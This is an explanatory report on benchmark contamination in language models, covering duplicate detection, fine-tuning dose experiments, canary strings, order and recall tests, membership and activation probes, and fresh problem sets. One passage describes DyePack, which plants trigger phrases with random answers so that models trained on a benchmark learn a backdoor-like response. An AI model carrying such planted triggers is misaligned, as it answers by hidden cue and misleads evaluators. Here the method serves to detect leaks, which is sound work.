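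The researchers used an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. For each test item, they took up to 100 candidates per dataset from the most similar 0.1% of texts. They then used an AI model to identify which candidates were semantic duplicates, and a stronger model to recheck the matches.

They found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of their CodeForces problems, which come from programming contests. All the standard filters combined caught only 11% of the CodeForces pairs and under 1% of the MBPP pairs. The fine-tuning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers had reported a score. The developers have since fixed this.

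Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed some duplicates that they had identified by hand. But false matches would inflate the figures. If the two judges together accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, a problem with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would have a 63% chance of counting as contaminated. This objection doesn't undermine the MBPP result, since about 40% of its closest candidates were duplicates, but the CodeForces figure is less certain.

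The team then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether any gain carried over. They used only the murder mysteries from MuSR, a benchmark of long stories that test reasoning, and paired them with TrueDetective, a set of detective stories. They paired ZebraLogic with science questions, and MBPP with HumanEval, another set of programming problems.

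| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Half it trained on | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates (reworded) | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
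| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Olmo 3's score on the unseen half of MuSR rose by over 20 points, as much as its score on the half it had trained on. Stored answers cannot explain the gain on unseen items, but the fine-tuning data included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so Olmo 3 may have learned how to approach this kind of mystery. Training on texts that were merely similar to MuSR items made almost no difference.

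Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", because the gain reached new items from the same benchmark but not the related one. The evidence that it did not reach related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective before and after, so a modest improvement in detective reasoning might not have shown up there, and science questions are a poor match for logic puzzles. HumanEval is a good match for MBPP, and semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points.

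A later experiment used a smaller proportion of duplicates. The researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP item, and applied that rate to MuSR. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each, including 500 semantic duplicates of 125 mysteries, an average of four per mystery. After ten passes through the data, the models outscored versions trained on clean data on the unseen mysteries by 11.4 points (Olmo 3), 9.9 (Qwen3, from Alibaba) and 11.4 (Qwen3.5). Part of the Olmo 3 gap came from the clean version getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

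The researchers call this dose realistic, which is debatable. They took the rate from simple exercises that many people have written independently, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data. In addition, one in twenty training examples was a murder mystery.

Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that contaminated models did no better than clean ones on unseen items, apart from small gains on two benchmarks, and sometimes did worse. They had scattered test questions and answers, without worked solutions, through the main training data. These items and everything else they inserted made up at most 0.08% of the tokens. Models seem to improve on unseen items only when the test items are more concentrated in the training data, come with worked solutions, or both.

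### Practice on the type of task

The MuSR gain looks more like practice than leakage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much practice distorts comparisons between 56 base models, which are models before their developers fine-tune them. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, when developers had begun to add exercises resembling benchmark tasks. They then fitted

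A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

where A is accuracy, C the computing power used in training, c the point at which scores start to rise above chance, r the chance score and ε random noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. It came to 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 19 points on the GSM8K word problems.

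To correct for unequal practice, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models before the test on the same material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics exercises. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned only copies of the older models, which produced gaps of about 9 and 22 points. Fine-tuning all the models further removed these gaps too.

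Memorized test items probably didn't cause the original gap. The newer models were better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know more. On two other benchmarks, they had no real advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, but led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions came with a list of options. On MMLU, their lead disappeared when the researchers removed the list.

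The adjustment also shrank the improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of computing power to about a sixth of its size. Apparent emergence, in which an ability seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, moved to much smaller models. On MMLU, older models had scored near chance until they reached roughly 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at around 410 million parameters and then climbed steadily with computing power.

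These results don't show that the newer models' abilities were fake. Fine-tuning may have taught the older models a real skill that the newer ones already had, and scores still rose with computing power after the adjustment. But evaluators who forecast from older models that never practised the format may be surprised by a model that has practised it and is otherwise no better.

### Does rewording the questions help?

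One remedy for contamination is to change the questions. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Either change removed the gains from contamination, and the models solved almost none of the problems. These models were too small to solve competition problems they hadn't seen, so the experiment shows that changing the questions can remove the benefit of word-for-word memory, but not that it leaves real ability intact.

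A model's score on an altered test question may understate its ability if the original question leaked. WinoGrande, one of the benchmarks in the Hubble experiments, consists of paired sentences that differ only slightly but have different answers. Models that had memorized one sentence did worse on its partner than on sentences they had never seen in any form. When a model fails an altered question, the leak may therefore have made it worse at that question.

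Rewording has the opposite problem when the leak was a paraphrase or a worked method. On MuSR, Olmo 3 did well on the original stories after learning from new ones built on the same logic. But Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions could not answer the original questions, although models trained on paraphrased biographies could recall the facts in them. Whether a paraphrase helps seems to depend on the material and the training.

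*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) compared 20 ways of altering a benchmark. The researchers first checked that a model was uncontaminated, then fine-tuned a copy on the original test. A good alteration should leave the uncontaminated model's results roughly unchanged (fidelity) and give the contaminated copy no advantage over it (contamination resistance). None of the 20 did well on both. Light edits can help detect word-for-word recall, but they can't replace newly written problems.

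### From small models to the largest ones

The main experiments on the amount of exposure and on forgetting used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Larger models memorize more from each copy, but developers also train them on far more text, which weakens the effect of each copy. Bordt and colleagues found no steady trend when model size and training data grew together, but their largest model had only 1.6 billion parameters. They estimate from the training settings of Meta's Llama 3 405B that it has forgotten the first 10% of its training data, but nobody has tested this by inserting questions into that data.

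The researchers also knew the dose exactly, but outside evaluators usually have to guess it. Some real doses are clearly large. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base can write out 96% of the HumanEval problems, with their reference solutions, without being shown them. Most of the fine-tuning runs were short and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The small models in the dose experiments also could not reason at length. A strong model might rebuild a solution from a hint that would be useless to these small models, so a dose that was harmless in these experiments could still affect a leading model.

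### What exposure does to the odds

Despite these limits, the results help estimate the leak term in Bayes' rule, which should be the probability that the answer was in the training data multiplied by the probability that the model retained something usable. Suppose the railway evaluators think there is a 30% chance that the engineers' rewrite was in the data. If they treat every exposure as a usable leak, the weight for a leak is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that the model has real ability, given that it passed, is about 5%. If they think only one exposure in ten leaves the model with a usable answer, the weight falls to 0.027 and the probability of real ability rises to about 30%.

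Exposure also accounts for a larger share of correct answers when the task is hard. Bordt and colleagues' largest model answered 52.1% of unseen questions correctly and 67.6% of those it had seen four times. If exposure never turned a right answer into a wrong one, about 77% of its correct answers on the exposed questions would have been correct anyway. Under the same assumption, if a model passed a harder task 2% of the time without exposure and 20% of the time with it, only one in ten of its passes after exposure would have happened anyway. Evaluators of a surprising result on a hard task therefore can't rely on the percentage from easier questions.

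The dose experiments suggest asking a developer how often the answer appeared in training, how late it appeared, and whether it came with worked reasoning. A single early copy of a long solution should raise suspicion only a little, but repeated copies in the fine-tuning data should raise it a lot.

Comparing a model's scores on the public and held-out halves of a benchmark is only a limited check on whether a high score reflects real ability. If the model does much better on the public half, something probably leaked. If it does equally well on both, evaluators can largely rule out memorized answers but not training on close variants. On MuSR, this comparison would have found a gap of less than one point, even though fine-tuning had raised scores on both halves by more than 20 points. To find out how far the ability extends, evaluators need a different test of the same skill, preferably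 one on which the model already scores well above chance and still has room to improve.

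## Canary strings and statistical tests for leakage

Developers can search their training data for a leaked answer, but outside evaluators usually can't and have to look for traces of the leak in the model's behaviour. If the railway engineers' repository contained a random 32-character code, for example, a model that could write out that code must have seen the repository or a page that quoted the code. Benchmark authors plant such codes, called canary strings, in their files for this purpose. Evaluators can also look for subtler signs that don't require a planted code, such as a preference for the questions' published order.

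### Measuring whether a model remembers a secret

Canaries began as a tool for studying privacy. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) wanted to know whether a model trained on private text might reveal something like a credit card number. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a language model on it. They then ranked all one billion nine-digit versions of the sentence by their probability under the model, and the version they had inserted came first.

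They summarize such results with a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank.

Here |R| is the number of possible secrets, and rank is the real secret's position when all of them are sorted from most to least probable. A secret ranked first out of a billion has an exposure of about 30. Researchers still use the formula, for example in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026).

A high exposure is evidence that the model saw the secret. If it never did, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of an exposure of e or more is at most 2⁻ᵉ. An exposure of 10 or more would occur by luck about once in a thousand times.

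A secret can have high exposure even if the model would almost never write it out. In the example above, the inserted number began with 2, but the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a user who asked for the number would have got a wrong one. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A canary they inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for them to extract it. By contrast, a small translation model completely memorized a canary that was inserted four times.

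Canaries normally have to be in place before training. Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, avoid this requirement by using random strings that already occur in training data, such as cryptographic hashes and shortened web addresses. Auditors can generate as many new strings in the same format as they need for comparison. A code repository's version history contains many such hashes, so if the railway evaluators had access to the model's word probabilities, they could check whether it assigns higher probabilities to the repository's real hashes than to invented ones.

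### A label for benchmark files

BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tasks from 2022, uses a canary to keep its tasks out of training data. The canary is a random hexadecimal identifier included in the task files. Developers can search for it before training and drop every document that contains it. Anyone can also test a trained model by asking it for the identifier. An identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that writes it out without web access has almost certainly seen it. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings so that existing filters would catch them too.

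Auditors also need a rule for deciding when a model has reproduced a canary. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, first looks for an exact match and then for a near match, in case the model gets a character wrong. It scores near matches by the number of single-character edits needed, as a share of the string's length. But 22 of the string's 28 characters only spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary". A model that guessed those and got the other six wrong would still match about 79% of the string, so the threshold has to be well above that.

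*AgentFairBench* uses the same canary string in its public repository and on its unpublished test items. It argues that if a model knows the string but its developer never had access to the repository, the private items must have leaked. But few developers could show that they never crawled a public repository. Using a different string in each place would directly distinguish a leak of the private items from exposure to the repository.

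### Do developers filter by the string?

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the earlier models that could reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. In November 2025, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce it reliably, and testers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could too.

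Dave Orr, who works at Google, confirmed that the company filters its training data by searching for the text of the tests rather than the canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* considers this weaker, because it misses discussions of test questions and benchmarks that Google didn't think to exclude. A commenter who claimed direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it catches copied questions whether or not the string is there. Each method catches leaks that the other misses. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* recommends using both, which would take little extra work.

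According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model and its test results, Anthropic does filter out documents that contain the canary string. It also drops documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, or that share more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with one. It isn't clear how the model learned the string anyway. It may have seen a copy with unusual formatting, which the system card gives as a reason why some test documents got past the filters.

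### Interpreting a canary result

A model may reproduce the string without having been trained on the test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts and discussions about AI evaluation. Some developers also add canaries to other kinds of text. Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic decided to add them to the transcripts it publishes, after a version of Claude Opus 4 picked up details from a paper about an earlier model's behaviour.

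*Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) describes a more direct check. The base version of GPT-4 could reproduce the canary string, and testers asked it for the code of 19 benchmark tasks. It perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of them. The post concludes that models do so well on benchmarks because they trained on the test data. The recall is good evidence that GPT-4 had seen those four tasks, but the string adds little evidence that it had seen the other 15. Suppose a model would recite the string 60% of the time if a given task was in its training data, and 50% of the time if only blog posts quoting the string were. Reciting it would then multiply the odds that the task was in the data by only 1.2.

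A string that exists only in the test files is much more informative. If the railway evaluators put a new code in their private files and a later model reproduces it, those files have leaked.

A model's failure to recite the canary string is weak evidence that it hasn't seen the test questions. Someone may have copied the questions without the string, or paraphrased them. The model may have seen the string too rarely to learn it, or its developer may have trained it to refuse to recite memorized text. Filtering weakens this evidence further. If a developer removes every document containing the string, the model can't learn to recite it, but may still see copies of the questions that lack it. Anthropic found that rephrased questions and solutions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had survived all its filters.

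### The order test

Oren and colleagues (2024) developed a test that needs no planted string. Suppose a benchmark's authors publish 500 questions in an arbitrary order. A model that never saw the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. A model that trained on the file may have learned that question 18 follows question 17. The auditor measures how probable the model finds the whole text in the published order, and then in many random orders. The p-value is

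p = (1 + shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / (1 + all shuffles).

If the published order scores higher than all 999 shuffles, p is 0.001. The auditor can set the false alarm rate by choosing a threshold for p, and doesn't need to know how the model works.

This guarantee depends on the published order being arbitrary. If the questions run from easy to hard, or are grouped by topic, a model that never saw them may also assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The auditor also needs the model's word probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold.

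In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) considers this the most statistically careful of the tests that don't require the training data. But he points out that it detects the dataset only as a file. It misses questions that reached the model as paraphrases, in a different layout or one at a time. It can't be used on the railway task, since a single item has no order.

### Planted answers

Benchmark authors can also plant answers that a model could learn only from their files. DyePack, a 2025 method, mixes marked items into the benchmark. Each group of marked items contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and a randomly chosen answer. A model that trains on the file may learn to give that answer whenever it sees the trigger. To test a model, the authors ask it questions containing the triggers and count how many of the planted answers it gives.

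Because the authors drew the answers at random, they can calculate the chance of a false accusation. If there are B triggers and K possible answers, a model that never saw the file matches each one with probability 1/K, and its chance of at least t matches is

Σ C(B, i) × (1/K)ⁱ × (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from t to B.

With eight triggers and ten options, a clean model has about a 0.00007% chance of seven or more matches and about a 0.5% chance of four or more. Even if the model strongly prefers option C, this doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because the random draw was equally likely to pick any option.

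The formula gives no guarantee about how many leaks the test will catch. A developer might copy only the genuine items, or paraphrase everything and lose the triggers. Benchmark creators also have to set up the method before publication.

### Asking the model to recite

Recall probes work on existing benchmarks. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a question and checks whether it can complete it, or asks for the official solution. OpenAI used such probes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

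Lan and colleagues ran one of these probes on Qwen2.5-Math, which had trained on GSM8K's practice questions. They gave the model the first 40% of each question, sampled 16 continuations and kept the best. They also ran a test that flags a question if the model assigns its wording a higher probability than almost all of a set of altered versions. They applied both tests to the original questions and to paraphrases.

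| Result for Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | GSM8K, paraphrased | MATH | MATH, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the best continuation with the real text (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Correct answer in at least one continuation | 40% | 18% | 39% | 19% |
| Questions flagged by word probabilities | 42% | 6% | 73% | 19% |

The model answered about 40% of the original questions correctly after seeing less than half of each question. That is hard to explain without memory, although some answers are small numbers that a model could guess. Both tests became much weaker on the paraphrases. The word-probability test calls a benchmark contaminated only if it flags more than 85% of the questions, so it classified none of the four sets as contaminated.

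These probes don't work on paraphrases, so Lan and colleagues rely on their immediate-answer test instead. As they removed more of the model's written reasoning, the accuracy gap between contaminated and clean questions widened. A model that reasons well can solve both kinds, so its reasoning hides what it has memorized.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it had stored the answer. Anthropic first suspected the AIME leak when Claude Opus 4.5 solved a problem whose answer is the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model got 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671, but then wrote the correct answer, 237. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorization, and its search of the training data found the rephrased questions. The transcript alone would have been less conclusive, because one step earlier the model had the correct count, 27,904. The fraction 27,904/32,768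 reduces to 109/128, whose parts add up to 237, so the model might have worked out the answer without writing down those steps.

### Solving the same problem again and again

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) has a model solve the same problem five times in separate sessions. Song assumes that the model will repeat a solution it remembers but vary one it works out. Some variation occurs even at temperature 0, because of small differences in how the hardware processes each request. Song's contamination score gives equal weight to how closely the model's solutions match the official one and how consistent they are with each other.

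He tested Claude Opus 4.6 on nine problems from SWE-bench Verified and judged three of them contaminated. On two of these, all five solutions were identical and close to the official one, and the model produced them in under six seconds without any analysis. On the third, it kept repeating a solution unlike the official one.

Song reports that the score perfectly separates contaminated problems from genuine ones, which would happen by chance 1 time in 84. But he settled on those labels after seeing the results. One of the three problems he had suspected beforehand looked genuine, and one he had chosen for its faulty tests looked contaminated. With the original labels, a result at least as good would happen by chance 4 times in 84, or about 5% of the time.

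The 45 runs also amount to only nine observations, since five attempts at one problem are not independent. Even if none of the six genuine problems raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. A simple bug with one obvious fix might also produce five identical solutions without a leak. The method is cheap and works on closed models, so it deserves a larger trial, but its error rate is still unknown.

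### Membership tests and why they often fail

Models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than new text. Membership tests use this difference to judge whether a particular passage was in the training data. The simplest test measures the average probability the model assigns to the passage's words. Others use only the least probable words, or compare the passage's probability with that of slightly altered copies.

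Researchers usually measure how well these tests work by the AUC, the chance that a random passage from the training data scores higher than a random passage from outside it. An AUC of 50% is chance. Duan and colleagues (2024), whose results Braun summarizes, tried such methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found them barely better than chance. Most training text is used only about once, among a huge amount of other text, so each passage has little effect on the model. Many passages from outside the training data also have near-duplicates in it.

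Some published results look much better, but often because the seen and unseen texts differ in other ways. If the seen texts date from before the training cutoff and the unseen ones from after it, the two sets differ in topic and style. Das and colleagues (2025) showed that a classifier could tell seen from unseen texts in several popular test collections without using the model. Shihab and colleagues had the same problem in their first experiments, which took the two sets from different sources. A classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 0.95. When they randomly split a single source instead, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.54.

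A faint signal can still be useful for a whole benchmark because it adds up over hundreds of questions. The auditor needs a comparison set that the model has not seen and that nobody could tell apart from the benchmark by reading it. Braun points out that most benchmarks have no such set. GSM8K is an exception because researchers commissioned a new set, GSM1k, to match it in difficulty and number of steps.

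### Looking inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads, may contain a sign that it recognizes a question. Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to find such a sign. They reported an AUC of 69.8% on a popular collection of seen and unseen texts, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method. But the seen and unseen texts in that collection also differ by date. On models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated, where this problem does not arise, the probe's AUC was 54.0% for items the model had seen once and 51.9% for items seen twice.

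Braun tried to improve on this with a probe that reads the activations before the model sees the answer. Activations computed after the answer may reflect whether the model considers it correct, so a probe that used them could simply be detecting the inflated score it is meant to explain. He also subtracts the separation that differences in the text alone would produce.

This worked in simulations but not on real models. The correction varied more than the random noise it was supposed to improve on. One result looked significant at first, but its p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for that variation. His method also detected no contamination in the models known to be contaminated. He concludes that we don't yet know whether models carry a general signal of familiarity. Until someone finds one, a negative result from an activation probe should hardly change an evaluator's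 view.

### How many questions a test needs

In August 2026, Shihab and colleagues worked out when auditors can detect contamination at all. The answer depends on the share of the benchmark that leaked, α, the number of questions the auditor checks, m, and the strength of the trace that a leak leaves. They measure this strength, e, as the difference between the average scores of leaked and clean questions, in standard deviations of the clean questions' scores. To catch a leak 80% of the time with 5% false alarms, an auditor needs roughly

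m = (2.486 / (α × e))².

| Strength of the trace (e) | Half the benchmark leaked | 10% leaked | 1% leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 questions | 618 | 61,800 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 2,472 | 247,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,472 | 61,800 | 6.2 million |

Most benchmarks have at most a few thousand questions, so an audit of this kind will usually miss a leak that affects only 1% of them. If leaked questions leave no trace in what the auditor measures, the audit will miss the leak however many questions there are. The formula is only a rough guide for a single item such as the railway task, but it implies that e would have to be about 2.5 for the audit to detect a leak.

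To compare the traces left by different kinds of leak, Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies each of 200 reading-comprehension questions and held out 200 others. Exact copies shifted the test's score by about 1.0 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.7, and questions with shuffled words by 0.4. Exposure to the answers alone left no detectable trace. The comparison is imperfect because the paraphrases covered only 138 of the 200 questions.

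The formula was also too optimistic when it gave a sample size of only a few dozen questions. In all nine valid trials, auditors who checked that many questions would have caught the leak less than 80% of the time, and in the worst case only 1% of the time. Simulating the actual test beforehand gave much better estimates. A separate method, which sets a guaranteed minimum on the share of leaked questions, never gave a minimum above zero. It would need about 3,500 to 79,000 questions per group to confirm that 10% to 20% had leaked.

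All these experiments used small models, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and required access to their word probabilities. They also required matched sets of questions that the model was known to have seen and not seen. An outsider auditing a closed model usually has neither, and Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the trace is unknown in that case.

### Turning a test result into odds

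If an auditor knows a test's error rates, Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change the odds of exposure, meaning that an item was in the training data. Suppose, for illustration, that a test detects 60% of exposed items and raises a false alarm for 5% of clean ones. A positive result is then 0.60/0.05 = 12 times as likely if the item was exposed as if it wasn't, so it multiplies the odds of exposure by 12. A negative result multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42.

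With a 10% detection rate and the same false-alarm rate, a positive only doubles the odds and a negative multiplies them by 0.95.

This calculation requires a test's detection and false-alarm rates, not just its overall accuracy. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models by Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in which only 201 of 335 audits (60%) were correct. If half the audited benchmarks were contaminated, a detection rate of 25% with 5% false alarms would produce that accuracy, and so would a detection rate of 60% with 40% false alarms. A positive result would multiply the odds of contamination by 5 in the first case and by 1.5 in the second.

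Auditors who run many tests need to correct for the number of tests, just as evaluators who run many attempts need to correct for the number of attempts. If five independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 23% chance that at least one will flag a clean item.

These likelihood ratios apply to whether the model saw the material in training, not to whether that caused it to pass. The figures below add the test to the earlier railway example, which started from a 30% chance that the engineers' rewrite was in the training data.

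| Test for exposure | Probability of exposure | Probability of ability after the pass, if every exposure gives a usable answer | If one exposure in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not run | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Positive | 84% | 2% | 16% |
| Negative | 15% | 10% | 40% |

After a positive test, the evaluators can be fairly confident that the rewrite was in the data. But the probability that the model has the ability still differs by a factor of eight between the last two columns, because the test did not measure the quantity that differs between them.

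The last column assumes that the test detects exposures equally well whether or not they leave the model with a usable answer. How true this is depends on the test. A model that can recite most of the rewrite has probably retained enough to use it, so a positive recall probe is direct evidence about why it passed. A test based on word probabilities can also detect traces too faint to help the model, like those in the small models that had seen MATH once and solved hardly any more of its problems than clean models did.

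## Results on fresh, unpublished and open problems

Evaluators can test a model on problems whose answers it is unlikely to have seen, instead of looking for traces of a leak. They can write new questions, use problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, or choose problems that nobody has solved. Passing any of these tests is usually better evidence of ability than passing an old benchmark. But new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, and graders often have no published answer to compare a new proof with.

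### New questions of equal difficulty

If a model does worse on new questions than on old ones, exposure to the old ones may have inflated its score. The new questions may also be harder, and both scores contain some luck, so

score on old questions − score on new questions = inflation + extra difficulty + chance.

The gap is a good estimate of inflation only when the other two terms are small.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, the best-known test of this kind. People wrote more than a thousand new word problems to match GSM8K. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized GSM8K. The strongest models of the time did almost as well on the new problems as on GSM8K, although GSM8K had been online since 2021.

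A finding of "almost nothing" doesn't rule out a small effect. If a model gets about 80% right on two sets of 1,000 questions each, chance alone can shift the difference between the two scores by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction, at 95% confidence, so an inflation of two points could easily go unnoticed.

The bigger problem is that the old and new questions may differ in difficulty. One check is to give both sets to a model whose training ended before the old questions appeared. Suppose this clean model scores 60% on the old questions and 54% on the new ones, while the model under suspicion scores 85% and 72%. The new questions seem to be about six points harder, which would leave about seven points of the suspect model's 13-point drop as inflation. This estimate is rough, because questions that lower a score of 60% by six points may lower a score of 85% by a different amount.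 Dekoninck and colleagues' conversion by rank handles this better than subtraction. On a very hard benchmark, however, any model old enough to be clean may score close to zero on both sets, so evaluators can't use it to compare their difficulty and need human solvers instead.

Coding benchmarks can use dates in a similar way, by recording when each task first appeared and comparing a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. The comparison is much more convincing with several models that have different cutoffs. If tasks became harder in March, every model's score should fall then, whereas if leaks inflated the earlier scores, each model's score should fall at its own cutoff.

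A model that does equally well on old and new questions may still have practised that type of task, as Olmo 3 had with the MuSR mysteries.

### Competitions held after the cutoff

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, sets six new problems every year. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the 2026 problems, which were released after all five models' training cutoffs. The researchers gave 7 points for a complete proof and none if an essential step was missing. They ran the models in harnesses, which are software that breaks up a task and calls the model repeatedly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed the contest in two harnesses, Anthropic's own coding agent and AutoFyn. None of the eighteen runs by weaker models in these two harnesses solved Problem 3.

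The choice of harness made a large difference to GLM 5.2, one of the weaker models. It scored 20.7 out of 42 in its developer's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. Evaluators who had seen only the first score would have found the second surprising, but the change of harness explains it without a leak or a faulty grader.

New problems don't protect against grader errors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that official markers gave an entry in the same Olympiad full credit on four problems but only one point on each of the other two, for a total of 30. Two automatic evaluations that used AI models as graders had given credit for the failed proofs. The AutoFyn team also relied on AI auditors, though three former Olympiad medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5's result is therefore strong evidence, but slightly weaker than an official perfect score would be.

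Six problems are also too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. A model with an independent 50% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five of the six about 11% of the time.

### Do hidden questions keep a benchmark useful?

Writing new questions every year is expensive, so some benchmark authors keep one set of questions private instead. If leaks were the main reason that benchmarks wear out, private ones should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this effect in 60 language benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models have become statistically indistinguishable and are close to the highest score anyone has observed. Their index is

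R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, saturation = exp(−R²),

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root when they calculate SE. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, top scores of 90% and 88% would give an index of about 0.82.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues classify as high. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Older and smaller benchmarks were more saturated, and age and size predicted saturation more consistently than whether a benchmark was public or private. The researchers advise benchmark creators not to rely on private test sets alone.

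The advice is sensible, but the comparison behind it is very weak because only four of the benchmarks were private. If the 29 highly saturated benchmarks were scattered at random among the 60, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four private ones was among them. On a simple count, then, even that result, the best possible for secrecy, would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance.

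Saturation is also a poor sign of whether answers leaked. A benchmark saturates if models really master the task, and the researchers acknowledge that the index can be high when the leading models all do equally badly. A leak could even lower the index if only one developer trained on the answers, because its model would pull ahead of the rest. The study therefore can't show whether hiding questions prevents leaks. It is compatible with the narrower claim that developers can practise for a well-known type of task without seeing the private questions.

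### Problems solved but never published

The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but whose proofs have never appeared online. Each problem therefore has a solution, and the mathematicians who found it can say how long it took.

The organizers released the first batch of ten problems in February 2026 and let anyone attempt them for a week. *First Proof* (2026) set no formal grading scheme, and nobody verified how much human help each system received. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least a couple had been open for years before their authors solved them. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that experts judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research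 agent.

The organizers controlled the second batch much more tightly. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch* that contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless its provider kept no record of the exchange. The organizers then tried several leading models on each candidate problem for up to 30 minutes, to remove problems that had a standard solution or followed from a nearby published proof. They discarded two candidates at this stage, and the models solved none of the ten that became the benchmark.

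This screening made the problems harder than a random sample of unpublished results. Some later successes may also reflect another attempt rather than a stronger system. A model that solves a problem one time in three will usually fail a single trial, and the problem will then enter the benchmark as if the model could not solve it.

The organizers ran four AI systems themselves, gave each one 24 hours and allowed no human help. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 resulting submissions without knowing which system had written them, and each submission had two or three referees. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. At least one system passed on 7 of the 10 problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its harness, which an academic team built and which mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, passed on six at a cost of about $350 per problem. In that paper's comparison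 on nine problems, querying GPT-5.5 Pro once per problem succeeded on four, at about $12 per query.

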